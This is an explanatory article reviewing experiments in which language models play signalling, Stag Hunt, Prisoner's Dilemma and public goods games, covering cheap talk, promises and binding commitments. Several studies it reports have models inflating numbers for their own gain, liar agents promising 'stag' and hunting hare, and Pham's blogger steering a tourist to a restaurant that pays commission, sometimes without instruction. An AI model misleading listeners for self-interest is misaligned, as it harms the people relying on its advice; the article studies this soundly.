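Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender. The prompt gave the true value, the bias and the sender's payoff or goal, and asked for one short message with no explanation. The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. In all, they called the eight models 39,569 times.

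The researchers used a statistical decoder as the receiver instead of a second model. They fitted it to pairs of messages and true values, and treated its best estimate of the true value as the receiver's action. The pooled results in the table exclude Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4 per cent of its answers broke the required format.

| Bias b | Share of uncertainty removed by the models' messages | Share removed in the most informative equilibrium |
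|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 their messages were still 4.5 times as informative as those in the best equilibrium. They typically reported the true value plus the bias, so a model that saw 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 would write "0.62". They didn't divide the range into intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of this sum, and at zero bias the models gave the true value. Following this rule perfectly would have removed nearly all the uncertainty at every bias, so some messages at the higher biases must have departed from it.

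The receiver's decoder learned to subtract the bias from the inflated number and landed on or near the true value, so the sender gained nothing by inflating it. A receiver who believed the number would have given the sender exactly the action it wanted. At a bias of 0.12, the median sender loss was 0.0163, slightly worse than the 0.0144 it would have been if the receiver had known the truth.

The models revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt was neutral, told them to maximise their own payoff, or said that accurate and honest communication was important. This is limited evidence about honesty, because a model could switch from "0.50" to "0.62" without affecting the measure. Both messages are equally informative to a decoder that accounts for the sender's habit. The 99.5 per cent figure is better evidence because it covers all three prompts. At that bias, the models still added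 0.01 when the prompt asked for honesty.

### Could the models have played the equilibrium?

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals, and how many there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias. The range was 65 to 80 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 20 to 64 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3. The four older models almost never named a correct interval.

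The reasoning models may not have worked out the intervals themselves, since the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. To check, the researchers asked for two more intervals than can exist at each bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been reproducing a familiar pattern for whatever number it was given.

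The researchers' original analysis hid the models' success with the hint. Its decoder took the first number in each message and used a single straight line to convert these numbers into estimates of the true value. That worked for bare numbers like "0.62", but it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, yet the decoder scored their informativeness at only 0.170. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. The percentages for the hint don't depend on any decoder, because the researchers got them by searching the text directly for correct intervals.

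Using the intervals hurt the sender, which did worse with the hint in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. This is because the decoder adjusts to whatever rule the sender has used. The effect is the same as if the sender had committed to that rule in advance, so it loses less by revealing everything than by playing the equilibrium.

The models can't have chosen their messages for this reason, because the prompt didn't say how the receiver would interpret them. Each call was also a separate round, so no model learned whether its exaggeration had worked. In the terms used for the human experiments, a sender who adds the bias is one step from the truth and expects the listener to believe her. The benchmark gave the models no reason to take a second step. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

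### Informative and truthful messages

A false message can be more informative than a true one. Suppose the true value is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12.

| Message | True as a statement about the value? | What a listener who knows the sender's rule learns |
|---|---|---|
| "0.50", from a sender who always gives the exact value | Yes | The value is 0.50 |
| "0.62", from a sender who always adds 0.12 | No | The value is 0.50 |
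| "Between 0.26 and 1", from a sender who plays the equilibrium | Yes | The value is between 0.26 and 1 |
| "1", from a sender who always says "1" | No | Nothing |

The first two senders have the same normalised mutual information score. The third scores well below them, although it never says anything false. The models' high scores are therefore not evidence that they are honest, and a low score would not have shown that they were lying.

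Whether "0.62" deceives anyone depends on the listener. A listener who knows the rule can subtract 0.12 to recover the true value, but one who takes the number literally chooses an action 0.12 too high, as the sender wanted. The decoder can correct for the rule because the researchers fitted it to the true values, which a real listener would not normally have. The benchmark therefore measures positive signalling but not positive listening.

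It is also unclear whether the models were making a false statement. They were prompted to send the receiver a message, not to report the true value. Since 0.62 is the action the sender wants, a bare "0.62" could be a request to choose 0.62, which would be self-interested but not untrue. The models could output only the message, so there is no way to tell from the text whether "0.62" was a request or a claim about the true value. A test of honesty would need a prompt that explicitly requests the true value.

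Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, used a language model as the listener. It played a tourist who wanted authentic Hawaiian food, and the model being tested played a local blogger giving advice. One restaurant served authentic food, and the other paid the blogger a 20 per cent commission. When instructed to push the paying restaurant and lie if necessary, most of the four models tested got the tourist to choose it nearly every time.

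Without such instructions, the rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the paying restaurant in 85 per cent of trials when the tourist trusted the blogger fully and both could see their past consultations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B recommended it in no more than half of trials when the tourist trusted the blogger only partly. When these three models did recommend it, the tourist accepted 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Each condition had only 15 to 30 trials, and the tourist had been told that he had little time to look elsewhere and expected to book a place the blogger suggested.

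The blogger had to name one of two restaurants, so unlike the senders in the numerical game, she couldn't exaggerate by a small, predictable amount that the tourist could subtract. If she always recommends the restaurant that pays her, he learns nothing from her advice about which one is authentic.

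## What makes an AI agent's promise credible?

Unlike the blogger, who made a claim about a fact, someone who makes a promise can mean it at the time and still break it later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes two reasons why agents that could all gain from cooperating may fail to do so. In an information problem, somebody lacks knowledge or has a false belief. In a commitment problem, somebody can't make a believable promise or threat, even if everyone knows all there is to know.

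In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a car is trying to cross several lanes, and the driver in the next lane will make room only if it then moves on. A signal solves the problem if he doesn't know where the car is heading, but it doesn't help if he suspects that the car will stay in his lane once it gets there.

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a pure commitment problem, which talk can't solve. Even a binding promise to cooperate unconditionally would fail, because the other player would still defect. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that a binding conditional promise would work. If one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, then with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other player gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates.

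The two problems often occur together, and solving one can remove the need to solve the other. A stag hunter who doubts her partner lacks information about his plans. Either a message she believes or a promise he can't break would remove her doubt.

### Promises to hunt stag

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested promises in a Stag Hunt with four language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If any hunt hare, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. Hunting stag gives a higher expected score only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30 per cent. If those three decide independently, each has to be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag. In some games, each model could send the others a single word before choosing.

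Without the channel, the four models never hunted stag. The abstract that Madmoun and Lahlou published in conference proceedings in March 2026 still gives the rate of cooperation with the channel as 48.3 per cent, but *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) gives it as 96.7 per cent for the same experiment.

The payoffs show that the higher figure is right. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family. With the channel, these groups had a reported cooperation rate of 50.0 per cent, but their average payoff was exactly 30 points, with no variation. In the three-round game, they could get 30 points only if all four hunted stag every time. Their true rate was therefore 100 per cent, twice the reported one, and doubling 48.3 gives 96.7 after rounding. The original calculation probably counted each word as a move other than hunting stag. The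 error also made talk look slightly harmful in the paired groups, which had cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time without the channel.

This stag hunt was an easy test of trust because nobody had a reason to lie. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so she gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. But in the two-player game that Lorè and colleagues use, a hare hunter gains 2 points by persuading the other player to hunt stag. The models also had to settle on a word, and 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds were "stag". Words such as "together" worked less well, which Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to the fact that they don't name an action.

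El Mir and colleagues added liars to the same game. In 720 trials with six model families, they varied the number of liars, the size of the group and who could see whose messages. Liars always sent "stag" but hunted hare, so a group with a liar could never catch the stag. Each trial lasted five rounds, and the agents could see everything from earlier rounds. The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag in the main four-model group, with 20 trials per row.

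| Number of liars | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the betrayal after one round, but many continued to hunt stag, which could benefit them only if the liar changed its behaviour. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45.

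A model's response to a broken promise seems to depend on the group as well as on the model. In El Mir and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o hunted hare for good in all 27 trials in which it wasn't the liar in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six. These results don't fit their view that models fall into two stable types.

Cooperation could also collapse when no agent lied. When each agent could see only its two neighbours' messages and the prompt said so, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four did so in 100 per cent of rounds. The researchers conclude that the models fail because they speculate about what they can't see.

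That explanation is plausible, but the second prompt also left out the number of players, so an agent that received two promises had no reason to think a third was missing. Even when every agent could see every message, cooperation was 70 per cent with the first kind of prompt and 100 per cent with the second. Some of the difference therefore came from the wording rather than from any restriction on messages.

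### Promises to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 pairs of small open models through ten rounds of four games, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before every round. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Stag Hunt; Snowdrift, in which each player does best to do the opposite of the other; and Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other does. They mainly measured switching, or how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all games and models, messages cut switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

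Most of this drop came from Qwen and Granite, whose switching fell by 83 and 74 percentage points, respectively. Switching fell by only 15 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. The models split the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 43.7% | 90.5% |
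| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 71.8% | 82.3% |

Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents alternated between the two actions. Across the four games, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents changed their action after every round. They did this even in Harmony, where alternating makes no sense. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating their last output, but didn't test this. If so, the messages broke a mechanical habit rather than making promises believable.

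Two agents can also behave steadily without cooperating, by defecting in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, joint cooperation rose from 42.2 to 72.3 per cent of rounds, and joint defection fell from 25.1 to 8.2 per cent. All four models cooperated more, though the gains for Falcon and Gemma were only about 10 points.

This is consistent with the theory that promises have no force in a single round, because the agents played repeatedly and didn't know when the game would end. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. An agent that breaks the agreement earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while an agent that keeps it earns 3 every round. Keeping it is at least as good if the chance of another round is one half or more. Then both cooperation and constant defection are equilibria, and talk can help the players reach the better one, as in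 the Stag Hunt.

It is less clear that the agents acted on each other's promises. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games from the original experiment, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely each model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that likelihood by 12.9 points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4. Labelling those unrelated sentences as the partner's made switching more likely, so Qwen's choices do depend somewhat on what its partner writes. For Granite and Gemma, the partner's latest message made almost no difference. Granite's large gains must have come from something else, perhaps from earlier messages or from writing its own.

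Madmoun and Lahlou report an even bigger effect with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a public goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared out equally. The models never cooperated without talk and always did with it. But the researchers set the multiplier to 4, so if four players share the pot, each gets back every token she puts in and the others gain too. Contributing then costs nothing. The result shows that talk can fix poor coordination among more capable models, but not that they keep promises at a cost to themselves.

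Models that share a language can also fail to find a good deal in the first place. In *Talk Is Cheap, Communication Is Hard* (2026), two agents play a repeated game in which they negotiate over several turns about how to divide shared resources between their private projects. A model working alone can find divisions that can't be improved for one agent without making the other worse off, but pairs of agents consistently miss them, whether the models are open or closed. The pairs coordinate worse without a shared record of their past dealings, though a long record can also hurt coordination. A way to enforce promises wouldn't be enough for these agents, because they would still need to find a good deal first.

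### Punishing a broken promise

Dafoe and colleagues divide commitment devices into "soft" ones, which change what an agent gains from each action, and "hard" ones, which remove some of its options. A fine is a soft device. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have promised to cooperate, and anyone who breaks the promise pays a fine. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 minus the fine, and cooperating earns 3, so any fine above 2 makes keeping the promise the better choice. If only half of breaches are detected, the fine has to be above 4.

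Unlike cheap talk, a promise backed by a penalty requires someone who can observe a breach and punish it. In a repeated game, the players can punish a breach themselves by refusing to cooperate later, but not every game lets them. In El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the honest agents could protect themselves by hunting hare, but they could not punish the liar, who got 3 points whatever they did. The threat also fails when everybody knows which round is the last. Madmoun and Lahlou quote a Mixtral agent that cooperated with its partner for the first two rounds of a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, then defected in the last because there were no future rounds to consider.

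Players in Madmoun and Lahlou's main experiment could punish each other directly. In each of ten rounds, four models got 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A player got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. Once the contributions were known, any player could spend a token to take three from another player.

Each model would have ended with 320 tokens if everyone had contributed everything, and with 200 if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody. The models averaged 211.7. Some groups had first played a series of other games and received written lessons from them, and many of those lessons recommended early defection. These groups averaged 153.6, well below the 200 they would have had by doing nothing.

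The models sent no messages in this game, so it tests punishment, not promises. Part of the problem was that they punished poorly. One DeepSeek agent thought it worthwhile to punish a player for contributing 10 tokens when the others had given between 12 and 15. A Qwen agent complained that others had punished it heavily for contributing about the average, and it gave nothing in the last round. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so agents that punish the wrong players can end up worse off than agents that can't punish at all.

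### Making the promise binding

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use a hard device. Each round of their game has three steps:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any agent refuses, all of them choose freely.

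A proposal on its own is cheap talk. It becomes binding only when every agent accepts the plan, so no agent risks keeping its promise while another breaks one. In Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. Suppose each agent proposes to cooperate, commits only if the other proposes the same, and defects if there is no deal. An agent that proposes to defect or refuses to commit then loses at least 2 instead of 1, and an agent that commits can't cheat. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection.

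Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to make all three decisions. As in DIAL, the training accounted for how changing one agent's proposal would affect the other agent's response. In a decentralised version, each agent estimated the other's behaviour from what it observed. Agents in both versions learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. Without a joint commitment, the probability of cooperation fell to zero. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer each other payments.

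Zhu and colleagues didn't run a version in which the same agents exchanged proposals without being able to commit, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from the binding step. They rely on theory for the case without commitment.

The method also worked in a game where no single-round deal helps both players. In each round, one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, so each gained a net 1 every two rounds.

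In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, groups of two to ten agents accepted the joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time, but accepting a plan didn't necessarily mean that everybody contributed. If the pot is shared equally and each agent can contribute one unit, full contribution would give five agents a total gain of 2.5. They got 1.99, which is about what four contributors and one free-rider would produce. Ten agents got 3.66 out of a possible 5. An agent may accept a plan that lets someone else free-ride because it would get less without a deal.

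These agents were also not entirely selfish in training. To steer them towards useful deals, Zhu and colleagues penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no deal. Each agent could still refuse a plan, but the penalty gave it a reason to consider the others when proposing one. Kramár and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied agents that negotiate in the board game Diplomacy. According to Zhu and colleagues, pairs of those agents looked for the agreement with the highest product of their two payoffs, so their search also gave some weight to the other side's interests.

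Binding commitment needs a system that controls the agents' actions and that all of them trust. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but harder when an agent promises to deliver goods next month or keep a secret, because no program can carry out the action for it. Every agent must also agree to the commitment, so any one of them can block it. In El Mir and colleagues' game, a liar would have had to either commit, and then be bound to hunt stag, or refuse. If the liar had refused, the others would still have lost the stag, but they would have known not to rely on the liar's promise.

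### Proving something instead of promising it

An agent can also back its words with evidence. If Sally can show the company a certificate of her ability, her claim is no longer cheap talk, and if she refuses to show one, the company can infer something from that. But the company might use the evidence to exploit her, so she may want to reveal it only in return for a binding promise about how it will be used. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) combines commitment and disclosure in this way.

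Zhu and colleagues say their approach may be impractical because it requires agents to reveal their models' source code. A language model's code and weights would also be weak evidence that it will keep a promise, because they don't plainly show what the model will do.
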